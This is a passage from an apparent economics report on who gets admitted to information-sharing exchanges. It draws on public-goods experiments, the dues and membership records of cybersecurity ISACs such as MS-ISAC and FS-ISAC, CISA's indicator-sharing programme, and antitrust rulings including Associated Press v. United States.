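When returns kept rising with group size, a single group of all nine people gave the highest earnings, both per member and in total. The societies moved towards it but usually stopped short. Charness and Yang made 56 observations of the seven societies after the starting groups had broken up. All nine people were in one group in 13 of these, eight were together in another 13, and seven were together in 11. If everyone contributed fully, admitting the ninth person would have raised the earnings of the other eight from about 59 to 64 a period, and the ninth person's from 25 to 64. The eight may have had reason to refuse, since they could not be sure that the ninth would contribute. Groups expelled only people who had contributed less than the group's average.

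In the second version, groups stayed small for a different reason. Four members who all contributed fully earned 40 each. A fifth who also contributed fully would have left that unchanged, while a fifth who contributed less would have reduced it, so the four could lose but not gain by admitting anyone. But the outsiders would have gained by joining, because people who contribute fully earn only 33 each in a pair and 36 in a group of three. The most common outcome, in 21 of 48 cases, was a group of four, a group of three and a pair. At full contributions, this division earns 335 in total, compared with 360 for a group of four and a group of five. The nine people never formed groups that could earn 360. This resembles the earlier example of 12 firms, nine of which gain by shutting out the other three.

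Charness and Yang published a later version of the study as *Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups in public goods*. As the title suggests, the large groups formed from smaller ones. When returns kept rising, groups merged 23 times, and 16 of those mergers took place at the first opportunity. In earlier experiments by Weber, managers could keep cooperation going in a large group if they built it up slowly, but seldom if they enlarged it quickly. Charness and Yang suspect that their groups could grow quickly because growth made each member richer, which it did not in Weber's experiments.

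Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, studied how groups grow in a weak-link game, in which everyone's earnings depend on whoever makes the least effort. Large, efficient groups formed in most communities when size brought advantages and people could leave or merge. Keeping an exchange's reports secret is also a weak-link problem, because one careless firm can leak them all. The comparison is imperfect because a firm saves money by neglecting its security, while nobody in the game gains by making less effort than everyone else.

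Two other experiments had less encouraging results. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, studied groups that had to agree to set up a body that could punish free riders. Larger groups were about 45 per cent more likely to fail, although individuals' preferences were similar. Detemple and Kosfeld say this was partly because of the voting rule and partly because people who had declined to take part were more reluctant to change their minds in larger groups. Buso, Di Cagno and Gueth, in *Voluntary Partnerships For Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, let people form partnerships to fund a good that outsiders could also enjoy. Some partnerships never formed, others did not reach the best size, and partners often contributed less than they could. The partnerships still significantly improved funding of the good over the rounds.

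### Minimum contributions and entry costs

A group can also exclude people automatically, by requiring a minimum contribution from anyone who wants to benefit. Swope (2002), in *An Experimental Investigation of Excludable Public Goods*, found that this rule usually raised contributions, but not always by enough to make people better off overall. Sometimes it lowered both contributions and welfare.

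The four-person game shows how this can happen. Suppose only people who contribute at least 10 tokens can benefit. If only one person contributes 10, he gets back 5 and loses 5. If all four contribute 10, each gets back 20 and gains 10. People therefore gain from joining only if enough others join, and those who expect the others to stay out will stay out too, including some who would have given 3 or 4 tokens without the rule. If three people contribute 10 and the fourth contributes nothing, the rule denies him 15 tokens that he could have received without reducing what the others get.

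Bchir and Willinger (2009), in *Do clubs foster provision success?*, put 132 students at the University of Montpellier into 33 groups of four for 25 rounds. Each student received 20 tokens per round and could contribute some to a group account. If the group's contributions reached a target, each token in the account returned half a token to every eligible member. Otherwise, the contributed tokens were lost. In some groups all members were eligible, and in the others only those who had contributed at least one token, the smallest possible contribution.

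| Target, out of 80 tokens | Success rate, everyone benefits | Success rate, contributors only | Average group total, everyone benefits | Average group total, contributors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 41.3% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 23.1 |
| 30 | 39.7% | 67.7% | 25.8 | 31.4 |
| 60 | 39.0% | 30.0% | 32.9 | 28.6 |

At the lowest target, the one-token rule increased the share of rounds in which all four members contributed from 17 to 79 per cent. Exactly one token, the minimum, made up 23 per cent of all contributions. The average gift among people who gave anything fell from 8.7 to 6.2 tokens. The rule therefore partly replaced larger gifts from a few people, but it brought in enough new contributors that total contributions rose by almost half.

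The rule did not help when the group needed 60 tokens. The average member had to give 15 of 20 tokens and risk losing them all, and a one-token minimum gives little assurance that others will do the same. The fall in the success rate could be chance, but subjects earned significantly less under the rule. In Bchir and Willinger (2008), *The provision of club goods in the lab*, exclusion had also lowered contributions and welfare at a high target. At the two lower targets, refunding everyone's tokens after a failure worked about as well as the fee, with success rates of 80.0 and 69.3 per cent. Each cell of the main experiment had only four to eight groups, so one or two unusual groups could noticeably change these figures. The later journal version, *Does a membership fee foster successful public good provision?*, also reports that a small fee has strong effects.

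The fee in this experiment was a contribution to the shared good, whereas an exchange's dues pay for staff and computers but add no warnings. So the result does not contradict the model in which fees at a financial exchange lead banks to stop reporting. The closest equivalent to the one-token rule would be requiring each firm to send in at least one report a year, and a firm could meet that requirement with a trivial report.

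*Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which subjects could show that they were willing to sacrifice part of what their private tokens earned. The sacrifice bought nothing, but it helped groups form and reduced free riding. With the sacrifice, a private token might earn 0.7 instead of 1. If a contributed token returns 0.5 to its owner, contributing then costs her 0.2 instead of 0.5. The sacrifice also discourages people who meant to keep their tokens. An expensive security audit before admission might similarly discourage firms that intend only to read, but also small firms that would have contributed.

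### Equal shares or voluntary pledges

Gailmard and Palfrey (2005), in *An experimental comparison of collective choice procedures for excludable public goods*, asked whether a group does better by excluding people who will not pay an equal share or by letting everyone in and accepting unequal payments. They put 66 students into groups of three, which changed every round. Each group could buy a shared good for 102. A die roll set each person's value for the good at 29, 45 or 90, and nobody knew the others' values.

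Under the first rule, each person offered to pay a third of the cost, up to half of it, or nothing. Those who offered enough split the cost equally, and the others could not use the good. Under the second, each person pledged an amount. If the pledges reached 102, the group bought the good, everyone used it, and any excess went back to members in proportion to their pledges. The third rule was the same as the second, except that members did not get the excess back.

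| Rule | Excludes people? | Correct decisions on buying | Share of available benefit obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Yes | 52.0% | 68.4% |
| Pledges, excess returned | No | 65.0% | 83.6% |
| Pledges, excess kept | No | 47.5% | 69.1% |

Equal shares did badly when people's values differed. Suppose the good costs 102 and is worth 29, 45 and 90 to the three members. The first will not pay a third of the cost, the second will pay a third but not half, and the third will not pay for it alone. If everyone answers truthfully, the group therefore goes without something worth 62 more than it costs. Groups with these values still obtained 19 per cent of the available benefit under equal shares, because some people did not answer truthfully. With refundable pledges, they obtained 60 per cent.

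People understated their values when they pledged, as Samuelson expected. With refunds, the median pledges were 22, 35 and 55, so the people who valued the good most understated its value most. But those pledges total 112, which is enough to fund the good. After the refund, the members would pay about 20, 32 and 50, which is not far from charging each member according to how much they value the good.

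Whether refundable pledges do better than equal shares depends on the setting. When all three members valued the good at 45, groups obtained the whole benefit with equal shares and only 69 per cent of it with pledges, though few groups had these values. Gailmard and Palfrey expect equal shares to do better in sufficiently large groups, because the incentive to understate one's value for the good grows with group size. A few firms with very unequal stakes in an exchange would be closer to the conditions in which pledges did better. They might each pledge an amount towards its running costs, admit everyone once the pledges covered those costs, and refund any excess.

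### From tokens to warnings

An experimenter who writes the payoff table sets the best group size, and subjects can see it in the table. Such experiments can test whether people reach a known best size, but they cannot show what size is best for an exchange of safety information. Firms would have to estimate the value of warnings, the chance of a leak and the loss from better-informed competitors, and they could easily disagree about all three.

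Warnings are non-rival, so a firm that shares one can still use it, whereas a laboratory subject gives up each token contributed. Reporting still takes staff time and may lead to embarrassment, a lawsuit or lost business. For a suspicious internet address, these burdens may be close to zero, which would make free riding less tempting than in the laboratory. For an accident that could lead to a large lawsuit, the temptation may be far greater, and the firm may prefer being expelled to reporting it.

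The subjects also had accurate information about who had contributed, which is probably the biggest difference from a real exchange. Charness and Yang's groups could expel low contributors because the computer reported each member's average. An exchange cannot tell a firm with few incidents from one that hides them, so if it expelled the firms that reported least, it might lose its most careful members. The high contribution rates are therefore better evidence about obligations that others can verify, such as paying dues or attending meetings, than about whether firms would report incidents candidly.

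Nothing leaked in these experiments, so a newcomer who contributed fully did no harm. The subjects also didn't compete outside the game, so a student lost nothing when an excluded student later did well. Leaks and rivalry would give firms additional reasons to keep an exchange small, so the exclusion in Charness and Yang's groups, if anything, likely understates how much firms would exclude each other. Anonymous numbers also protected the subjects' reputations. Concern for reputation could make firms more willing to admit others if customers or regulators learned which firms an exchange had turned away.

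The stakes were also small, about $20 for a 90-minute session, and each student decided alone, without lawyers or shareholders. *From the lab to the field* moved a membership-fee experiment in stages from students to farmers in an association that managed an irrigation system. A similar experiment with firms' security staff could give each player private bad news that he could hide, let players pass on what they heard from others, and pay each player less when a competitor did well.

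## Records and surveys of exchanges already running

Firms that run a real exchange don't know its exact payoffs, but their records show how many members joined, what they paid and how much information they shared. The fullest records come from American exchanges of cybersecurity information, partly because public money supported some of them and government auditors reviewed the results. These exchanges mostly share vulnerabilities and threat indicators, such as suspicious internet addresses, so their experience is a better guide to sharing that kind of information than to disclosing accidents.

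### How many members join

ISACs vary in size. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a June 2015 briefing for the US Congress, the exchange for information technology companies had 33 members. Virtually every registered electricity provider belonged to the electricity exchange. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, had 18,574 members by the time it lost its federal funding in 2025.

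Competition may explain part of the difference between electricity and information technology. Electricity providers mostly serve separate territories, so one seldom loses customers when a warning helps another. They also share a grid, so a failure at one can spread to its neighbours. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation runs their exchange and also sets standards they have to meet, which probably makes recruitment easier. Technology companies compete much more directly, and in 2015 Google, Apple, Facebook and Adobe were all outside their industry's exchange. Google and Facebook did have another route to its information, because the exchange passed reports to a coordinating council whose alliances included them.

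These figures show the size at which recruitment stopped, which is not necessarily the best size for members or overall. An exchange of any size can also have too little information to share. The food industry's ISAC closed because its members did not share enough.

Large exchanges often contain smaller ones. The financial industry's exchange, FS-ISAC, sorts its members into nine tiers. In its 2025 membership chart, only firms in the top four tiers may send their chief information security officer to a monthly meeting with peers, which FS-ISAC describes as confidential and trusted. Only the top two tiers may join the team that coordinates what firms tell the media in a crisis. FS-ISAC sends warnings about critical vulnerabilities much more widely. One would expect discussions to be more restricted than warnings if firms speak less candidly to larger audiences.

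FS-ISAC sets a firm's tier by its industry and its assets, revenue or assets under management. Size is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of how likely a firm is to leak or how much it contributes. For example, a large bank with careless staff can attend the confidential meeting that is closed to a small bank that reports every incident.

FS-ISAC describes its size by its members' assets, which it put at $100 trillion in 2023 (*A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy*, 2023) and again in 2026. Assets indicate how much the exchange might protect, but they are a weak guide to its chance of spotting a new attack, which depends more on how many separate firms are watching. A thousand small banks may see an attack that one very large bank misses.

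### Whether dues follow size, use or cost

Three exchanges publish dues that show how they divide their costs among members. Health-ISAC, which serves hospitals, drug companies and other health organisations, charged between $2,400 and $95,000 a year in 2024, and the five lowest rates were the same in its 2026 table. Australia's CI-ISAC, which covers many sectors, including energy, water, transport, food and universities, publishes its 2026 rates and its targets for 2027 in *Membership*. MS-ISAC's rates run from $1,495 to $29,995, according to *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* by the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs the exchange.

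| Exchange | Basis for dues | Lowest yearly dues | Highest yearly dues | Dues per $1 million of revenue or budget, top of lowest tier | Same, bottom of highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-ISAC, 2024 | Revenue | $2,400 | $95,000 | $24 | $0.95 |
| CI-ISAC, 2026 | Revenue, budget or funds managed | $1,500 | $45,000 | $150 | $9 |
| MS-ISAC, from October 2025 | Operating budget | $1,495 | $29,995 | $60 | $30 |

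(CI-ISAC's amounts are presumably in Australian dollars.)

In all three, larger members pay more, but not in proportion to their size. A health company with $100 billion in revenue has a thousand times the revenue of one with $100 million, but it pays only about 40 times as much as the smallest members. In the earlier example of three firms, by contrast, dues proportional to revenue kept everyone in. One likely reason for the difference is that the value of a warning rises more slowly than revenue, since a very large company has its own security staff and would have found many of the weaknesses anyway. An exchange may also hesitate to charge its largest members more because it would lose a lot of information if they left.

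Tiered dues rise in sudden jumps. When a hospital group's revenue passes $100 million, its Health-ISAC dues rise from $2,400 to $10,000. If access is worth $6,000 to the group, this growth will cause it to leave. A smooth formula would avoid the jumps, although a table with a few tiers is easier to explain and check.

An exchange's costs determine how much it has to raise in total, and its members split that total according to size. CI-ISAC is raising its rates for 2027 to pay for new capabilities, including exercises and monitoring for stolen passwords. The lowest and highest tiers will both pay two-thirds more, while one middle tier will pay 20 per cent more. The Center for Internet Security, which operates MS-ISAC, says in its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* that dues will rise if federal funding falls.

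The exchanges charge for use mainly when it consumes resources. FS-ISAC members in every tier pay extra for practice sessions in which technical staff respond to a simulated attack, because these sessions take up equipment and instructors' time. MS-ISAC charges extra for software that protects individual computers. In theory, reading a report should be free when one more reader costs nothing, and none of the three published schedules includes a fee for it.

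FS-ISAC's chart departs from that rule in another way. The smallest firms get one login to its main intelligence library, the fifth tier gets 10, the first gets 100 and the highest has no limit. Automated feeds, which send indicators straight to a firm's computers, are unavailable to the two lowest tiers, cost extra for the next three and are free for the top four. A second reader at a small bank would cost FS-ISAC almost nothing, so the limit on logins rations access rather than saving money.

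FS-ISAC assigns firms to tiers by size, so a firm cannot choose its tier the way firms chose between the full reports and the summary in the earlier example. The limits on each tier may instead help justify charging large firms more, since a large bank can see that it gets 100 logins for its money. Health-ISAC and CI-ISAC give every tier the same core benefits and vary only the dues.

Low prices have not been enough to attract most small firms. In 2015 FS-ISAC memberships ranged from a free tier with limited benefits to full membership at $49,950 a year. New York State found that 60 per cent of large banking organisations belonged, compared with 25 per cent of small ones. The free tier may have offered too little, or small banks may have lacked staff to read and act on what they received. If staffing was the problem, lowering the price further would do little, and it would help more to send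 small banks a short summary of what to do.

The Congressional Research Service also noted in 2015 that full membership of an ISAC cost between $10,000 and $100,000 a year, too much for small and medium-sized businesses. Today a small clinic can get Health-ISAC's full benefits for $2,400. Firms that don't join can still learn indirectly from breaches elsewhere. A consultant who investigates a breach at one company takes that experience to the next client, and an insurer that pays for a breach may learn enough to warn its other customers. Consultants and insurers sell some of the same information that an exchange shares, usually without revealing where they learned it.

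None of these schedules gives members a discount for submitting reports, so they don't solve the problem that led Liu and colleagues to propose replacing FS-ISAC's fees with insurance premiums. The Congressional Research Service noted that ISACs generally cannot prevent free riding. It suggested that informal networks may do better, since people who know one another can stop sharing information with a colleague who never reciprocates.

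### What happened when a free exchange began to charge

MS-ISAC shows the effect of charging for membership unusually clearly, because it went from free to paid within a few months. For more than 20 years, federal money let state and local governments join for free. The Trump administration called MS-ISAC's services redundant, cut part of the funding in early 2025 and let the rest expire on 30 September. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that the funding agreement had been worth $48.5 million a year. That came to about $2,600 for each of the 18,574 members.

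Eight months later, Cybersecurity Dive counted 5,618 members, a fall of about 70 per cent. They included 21 states and two territories, down from all 56 before the change, and roughly 2,700 local bodies such as cities, school districts and police departments. Another 2,895 local bodies were members because 15 states had paid for everyone within their borders.

In the earlier example of a break-even exchange, a modest price kept out only a tenth of the potential members. MS-ISAC's price kept out far more, even though a body with a budget below $25 million paid only $1,495. Some of those it kept out presumably valued the exchange very little, since they had joined when it was free. Kentucky, for example, reviewed its membership and concluded that it was not worth the money.

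But a refusal to pay often reflected a government's budget more than the value of the information. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, so nearly 500 local bodies lost access. Other states had already passed their budgets for the year when the fees arrived. Federal officials had also forbidden governments to spend a particular cybersecurity grant on membership, so some may have had money they could not use. The fee therefore tested whether each government could find the money at short notice, which is a much weaker test of value than Demsetz's toll on a bridge.

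John Gilligan, who heads the Center for Internet Security, argued that local governments' willingness to spend their own scarce money on membership showed that the service did not duplicate others. This is a fair reply to the charge of redundancy, at least for the members who paid. Officials who had cut the free service could not have had this evidence while it was free.

Losing so many members has an exclusion cost that the exchange's accounts do not record. If, for illustration, the 12,956 lost members valued membership on average at half the lowest fee, excluding them would lose almost $10 million in benefits a year, about a fifth of the old federal funding. Sending them the same reports by email would cost very little. This comparison leaves out the residents who depend on a town's water system or a county's emergency call centre, and the personal help that some members received, which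 does use staff time.

Losing members can raise fees for those who stay. If MS-ISAC still cost $48.5 million a year, an equal share for each of its 5,618 members would be about $8,600. Higher fees would drive out more members and raise fees again for the rest, as in the example where equal shares ended an exchange. MS-ISAC has avoided this so far by cutting staff and automating work such as onboarding. Its operator also spent about $1 million a month supporting it in 2025 and still provides some support. Of the 1,592 members in the lowest tier, 254 get a discount or free membership.

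The change also gave local governments a reason to wait, and many told MS-ISAC that they wanted to see whether their state would pay for them. To discourage this, the operator promised to refund or credit the unused part of a membership if the state joined later, and gave 18 months for the price of 12 to those that signed up before September 2025. The refund removes most of the risk of paying early, so a local government that still waits is probably short of money or doubtful about the value.

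The Center for Internet Security has claimed that paid memberships cover close to 28,000 eligible organisations, more than the exchange had when it was free. The June 2026 count was 5,618 members, and the difference probably consists of local bodies that have not enrolled although their state has paid. If the two figures are comparable, only about one in five of the bodies that could join through their state has done so. Even when membership is free, enrolling and reading the reports take time.

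The effect on the information seems to have been much smaller than the effect on membership. In June 2026, MS-ISAC was still collecting data from about 400,000 protected computers and other devices, thousands of users of a service that blocks harmful websites, and nearly 1,100 network sensors, all only slightly fewer than before. This suggests that most of the departed members had read reports without supplying much data, so admitting them had neither burdened nor benefited the others much.

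The evidence on quality comes largely from the organisation that sells the memberships. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* concluded that the cuts had a minimal and in some respects positive effect on its threat intelligence. In autumn 2025 Gilligan had accepted that there might be a small drop. Some departures had also not yet taken effect in June 2026, when thousands of local bodies had neither cancelled nor started to pay. MS-ISAC had only recently begun removing them, starting with those that used few of its services.

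Members may value belonging for reasons other than the information. Insurers consider ISAC membership when they decide whether to cover a local government and on what terms. If membership lowered a town's premium by more than the $1,495 fee, the town could sensibly join and never open a report. The number of paying members may therefore overstate how much they want warnings.

### What people outside still receive

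MS-ISAC shares some of its information with governments that do not pay. It publishes security advisories, usually within 72 hours of emailing them to members. It releases its finished reports publicly about two weeks after members receive them, once staff have removed restricted material. Anyone can also use a feed of indicators that come from public sources or no longer turn up in members' cases.

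The exchange decides what it can release using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels for how far recipients may share information. Red limits information to the people who receive it directly, amber mostly to their organisations, and green to the wider community. Information labelled clear can go to anyone. As information about a threat becomes less sensitive, staff can change its label from amber to clear and publish it.

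The two-week wait rations information by delay. Its purpose may be to allow time for removing names and details, which protects the members who reported an attack, or to give governments a reason to pay, since it does both. Exclusion does the most harm when a warning is urgent, although urgent warnings cost no more to send to a small town than to a state capital.

### A free exchange open to almost everyone

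The US government also runs a free exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started in 2016. Participants' computers send and receive threat indicators and measures for blocking attacks. Federal agencies, state and local governments, companies, ISACs and foreign partners can take part once they have signed an agreement. The shared information is divided into three collections, one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for a group of outside organisations that have signed a further agreement.

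*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, describes the record of that sharing.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
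| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024, although taking part was free throughout. MS-ISAC lost about the same proportion of its members when it began to charge. Charging can therefore drive members away, but members can also leave a free exchange.

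The amount shared bears little relation to the number of participants. In 2022 a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing, and the federal collection shrank by 99 per cent. In March 2024 a cybersecurity company joined, and that year it supplied 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one. It added more than 4 million items to each, so all the other participants supplied at most about 2.3 million of the 10.3 million items added to the two collections that year. If the company sent the same items to both collections, the total counts them twice.

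Unlike the identical firms in the worked example with leaks, the participants contribute very different amounts. Losing one particular participant can remove most of the information in the exchange, while losing a hundred others may barely change the totals. In an exchange like this, who the members are matters more than how many there are, and an admission fee that deterred a major supplier would be a bad mistake.

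The auditors blamed the fall in participation mainly on a lack of outreach. After an earlier review, covered in FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, they had recommended a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. CISA began developing a strategy in September 2024, but the recommendation was still open a year later.

Poor information may have been at least as important. In interviews for the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), federal and private participants said that most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. An internet address is not much use without a note on who used it, against whom and how recently. A firm that automatically blocked every such address might cut off customers, and investigating each one would take a very large staff. The auditors attributed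 the problem to the system's limited functions, too few staff and external factors, and had found the same difficulties in 2017 and 2018.

The 2022 audit also shows that the system filtered very little. In 2020 the number of indicators it shared differed from the number it received by less than a tenth of 1 per cent. In 2024 it shared an average of about 28,000 items a day. Doubling the number of participants would not have supplied the missing context and could well have added to the noise. The earlier test for crowding imagines an exchange with twice the members and twice the budget. Under that test, the extra money might have helped if CISA had spent it on analysts who could explain the indicators.

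An open exchange also has little power to punish free riding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate bill for the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would have stopped the government from requiring companies to share information in order to receive it. Such a programme could not adopt Kirby's rule of giving results only to contributors.

Participants use the system for free, but CISA puts its average running cost at $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024, more than Health-ISAC charges its largest members. The per-participant figure overstates the cost per beneficiary, because some participants are ISACs or security companies that pass the indicators on to many others. Earlier spending on the system is harder to judge. The Record reported that CISA spent $31 million in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 on all its information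 sharing but had no detailed breakdown.

CISA told the auditors that the number of indicators had increased by 162 per cent between 2019 and 2020, but it could not provide evidence to confirm this. Even an exact count would not measure safety, because an address that stopped a major attack counts the same as one that everybody had already blocked.

For the 2025 audit, the Inspector General's staff asked 135 participants what they thought of the programme. Only ten replied (7.4 per cent), all of them private organisations, and they described it as useful and effective. Organisations that find a service useful are more likely to answer questions about it than those that have stopped paying attention, so this is weak evidence about the other 125. The replies are also hard to reconcile with the complaints in the 2022 audit, though the service may have improved in between.

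CISA told the auditors in 2025 that it had no immediate or near-term plans to close the system. It committed to weighing the costs and benefits by June 2026, and planned to make the system part of a broader exchange that would also carry other kinds of threat information.

### Legal risk as part of the access price

Besides paying dues, a firm that shares information may pay lawyers, lose customers or be sued. The ISACs' council told government auditors in 2004 that the benefits of sharing were often hard to see, while the "risks and costs of sharing are direct and foreseeable". In a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, technology executives said their main worry about a data breach was losing customers' confidence and revenue, rather than the direct losses.

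These fears may be exaggerated. After the retailer Target disclosed in December 2013 that thieves had stolen customers' card details, its share price rose 19 per cent over three months, while Costco's rose 9 per cent, Walmart's fell 3 per cent and Best Buy's fell 22 per cent. One company's share price is weak evidence because many other things affect it, and several academic studies have found that breaches lower share prices. But managers decide whether to report based on what they expect to happen, so an exaggerated fear can keep a report out of an exchange as effectively as a justified one.

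The 2015 Act reduces one of these risks by protecting companies from certain lawsuits when they share cyber threat information. This protection lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has since extended it only until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations want it to last until 2035.

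Legal protection that may expire in a few months is worth less to a firm than permanent protection, because the firm has to consider what the law will be when someone sues. It may also spend more on legal advice before joining an exchange that could soon lose that protection. CISA's officials expected the volume of indicators to fall if the Act expired. Comparing how much firms shared before, during and after the two lapses would show how much legal risk matters better than asking firms would, since the lapses changed that risk without changing anyone's dues.

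Industry groups have made the same argument about a newer exchange, the Treasury Department's Gold Eagle clearinghouse. It brings companies and government agencies together to find and repair software vulnerabilities, which AI systems are making easier to discover. In a July 2026 letter, the groups told House leaders that the clearinghouse depended on the Act's protections and would be at risk without them. They were lobbying for the extension, so they had reason to stress the danger.

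## Court rulings on who may be kept out

An exchange's records show who joined and who left, but usually don't show what happened to firms that could not get in. Competition cases provide some of that evidence. Excluded firms or governments can sue, and the judgments describe how members kept competitors out and what those competitors lost. The cases overrepresent harmful exclusions, because harmless ones rarely end up in court.

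In the United States, these cases arise under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically ("per se"), such as price fixing. They judge the rest by weighing their effects, under the "rule of reason."

### A news exchange and its local rivals

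The Associated Press (AP), the defendant in *Associated Press v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1945), worked much like a safety information exchange. Publishers of more than 1,200 newspapers ran it as a non-profit cooperative. Each paper sent in its district's news, AP added reports from its own staff and from foreign agencies, and one member's use of a story did not prevent others from using it. The by-laws forbade members to pass this news to outsiders, and a member that broke the rules risked a $1,000 fine, suspension or expulsion. These rules bound 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies, with 83 per cent of total circulation.

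AP's board could admit a paper free of charge if it competed with no member. If a paper would compete with a member in the same city and at the same time of day, and that member objected, the paper had to win a majority vote of the members. It also had to give up any exclusive rights to other news services, let its competitor have those services on the same terms if asked, and pay AP 10 per cent of all the regular dues that members in its field had paid since October 1900.

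AP's earlier rules excluded competitors more directly. It began as an Illinois company whose members had an absolute veto over competitors' admission. After the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against it, AP reorganised in New York and replaced the veto with a "right of protest", which only four-fifths of all members could overrule. It adopted the 1942 terms after complaints led to a Justice Department investigation.

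### How a price can keep a firm out

Under the 1942 terms, a new morning paper in New York would have owed $1,432,142.73 to join AP, about 11 per cent of everything AP and its subsidiaries spent that year. In Chicago the figure was $416,631.90. The payment did not reflect the cost of serving another paper, since an applicant without a local competitor could join for nothing. It also grew every month as the existing members paid more dues. Newcomers could not always avoid such payments by using another agency. In 26 cities, papers with AP service also held contracts with AP's two main competitors, United Press (UP) and International News Service (INS), that required a newcomer to pay those papers large sums.

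The trial judges found that AP had designed the payment to compensate members for the competition they would face. In club theory, a newcomer that compensates members for the loss it causes seems to leave everyone better off. That reasoning holds for crowding and leaks, which harm everyone concerned. Lost sales are different because readers gain from lower prices or a better paper when a new paper takes business from an old one, and the fee does not reflect that gain.

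Suppose the only morning paper in a town earns 100. If a competitor entered, each paper would earn 44 and readers would gain 39 from lower prices. The old paper would lose 56, so it would need a fee of at least 56 to accept the newcomer, but the newcomer would pay no more than 44. The fee would therefore keep the newcomer out just as a veto would, even though its entry would raise the total benefit by 27.

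### The ruling and the dissents

The Supreme Court ruled against AP by five votes to three. Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the by-laws restrained trade on their face, whatever their past effect and whether or not AP had a monopoly. A single owner may generally choose its customers, but competitors may not combine to deny something to their rivals, even if they organise as a membership body. AP argued that its news was not indispensable because other agencies also sold news. Black answered that requiring indispensability would leave the Sherman Act with no practical force.

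Owen Roberts, joined by the Chief Justice, replied that AP's members were only keeping what they had produced at their own expense. Any reporter could cover the same events. UP and INS together spent over $5 million more than AP in 1942, and more than 600 American papers took UP's service without belonging to AP. Nobody had named a paper that closed or failed to open for lack of AP news. Frank Murphy, dissenting separately, thought the members had earned their advantage, that making them share it would discourage enterprise, and that the government should have had to prove harm at a full trial.

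Roberts's figures cover papers that managed without AP, so they leave out papers that were never started. The majority also had little direct evidence of harm. It was inclined to accept the trial court's finding that AP had held back competing papers, but it did not base its decision on that finding. The case therefore shows clearly what members will do to keep out a competitor, but it is weaker evidence of how much exclusion harms the competitor.

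Murphy's worry about enterprise applies less to safety warnings, since a firm learns about its own accidents whether or not anyone pays. Felix Frankfurter, who agreed with the result, relied on the public's need for news from many sources, and wrote that truth and understanding "are not wares like peanuts or potatoes". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* describes the case as a contest between the rights of dominant newspapers and those of readers and smaller papers. People whom an AI accident might harm have a similar interest in firms receiving warnings. But this part of the argument for opening AP is also weaker for safety information. AP's members collected news to print it, while widely sharing details of an unrepaired vulnerability can make it more dangerous.

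The January 1944 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *U.S. vs. The Associated Press, et al*, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, still let AP restrict admission. It required only that members in the applicant's own city and field have no power to set or waive conditions for admission, and that the by-laws bar AP from considering the effect on competition. The judges did not find AP's ban on passing news to outsiders unlawful by itself, and blocked it only until AP changed its admission rules. Justice William Douglas, concurring, noted that the Court had not ordered AP to serve every applicant. He left open what would happen if AP later froze its membership.

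### Expulsion from a buying cooperative

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing* (1985) came out differently. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Northwest was a cooperative through which about 100 office-supply retailers bought their stock. Outsiders could buy from it at the same prices, but only members received a share of its profits as a yearly rebate. In 1978 the members expelled Pacific without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Northwest later said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership, while Pacific said the members were punishing it for running its own wholesale business.

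An appeals court held that the expulsion was automatically illegal. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because such cooperatives usually help small shops compete and need rules to work. For an expulsion to be automatically illegal, the expelled firm must show that the cooperative has "market power or unique access to a business element necessary for effective competition". Pacific had shown neither. Its last annual rebate was about $10,000, or 0.13 per cent of its $7.6 million in sales.

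An expulsion that fails this test can still be unlawful under the rule of reason, where motive can count. If the expulsion had little to do with the cooperative's legitimate purposes, a court might infer that the members meant to harm a competitor. Unequal terms can also be as bad as expulsion if they put a firm at a severe disadvantage. The lack of a hearing made no difference because the antitrust laws do not require one.

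The test can be reconciled with the rejection of AP's argument that its service was not indispensable, because an exchange can have market power without being indispensable, and AP's members produced most of the country's newspapers. AP's by-laws also openly singled out members' competitors, whereas a rule requiring members to report changes of ownership has an ordinary business use, such as checking that they can pay their bills.

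### Europe's conditions for a shared register

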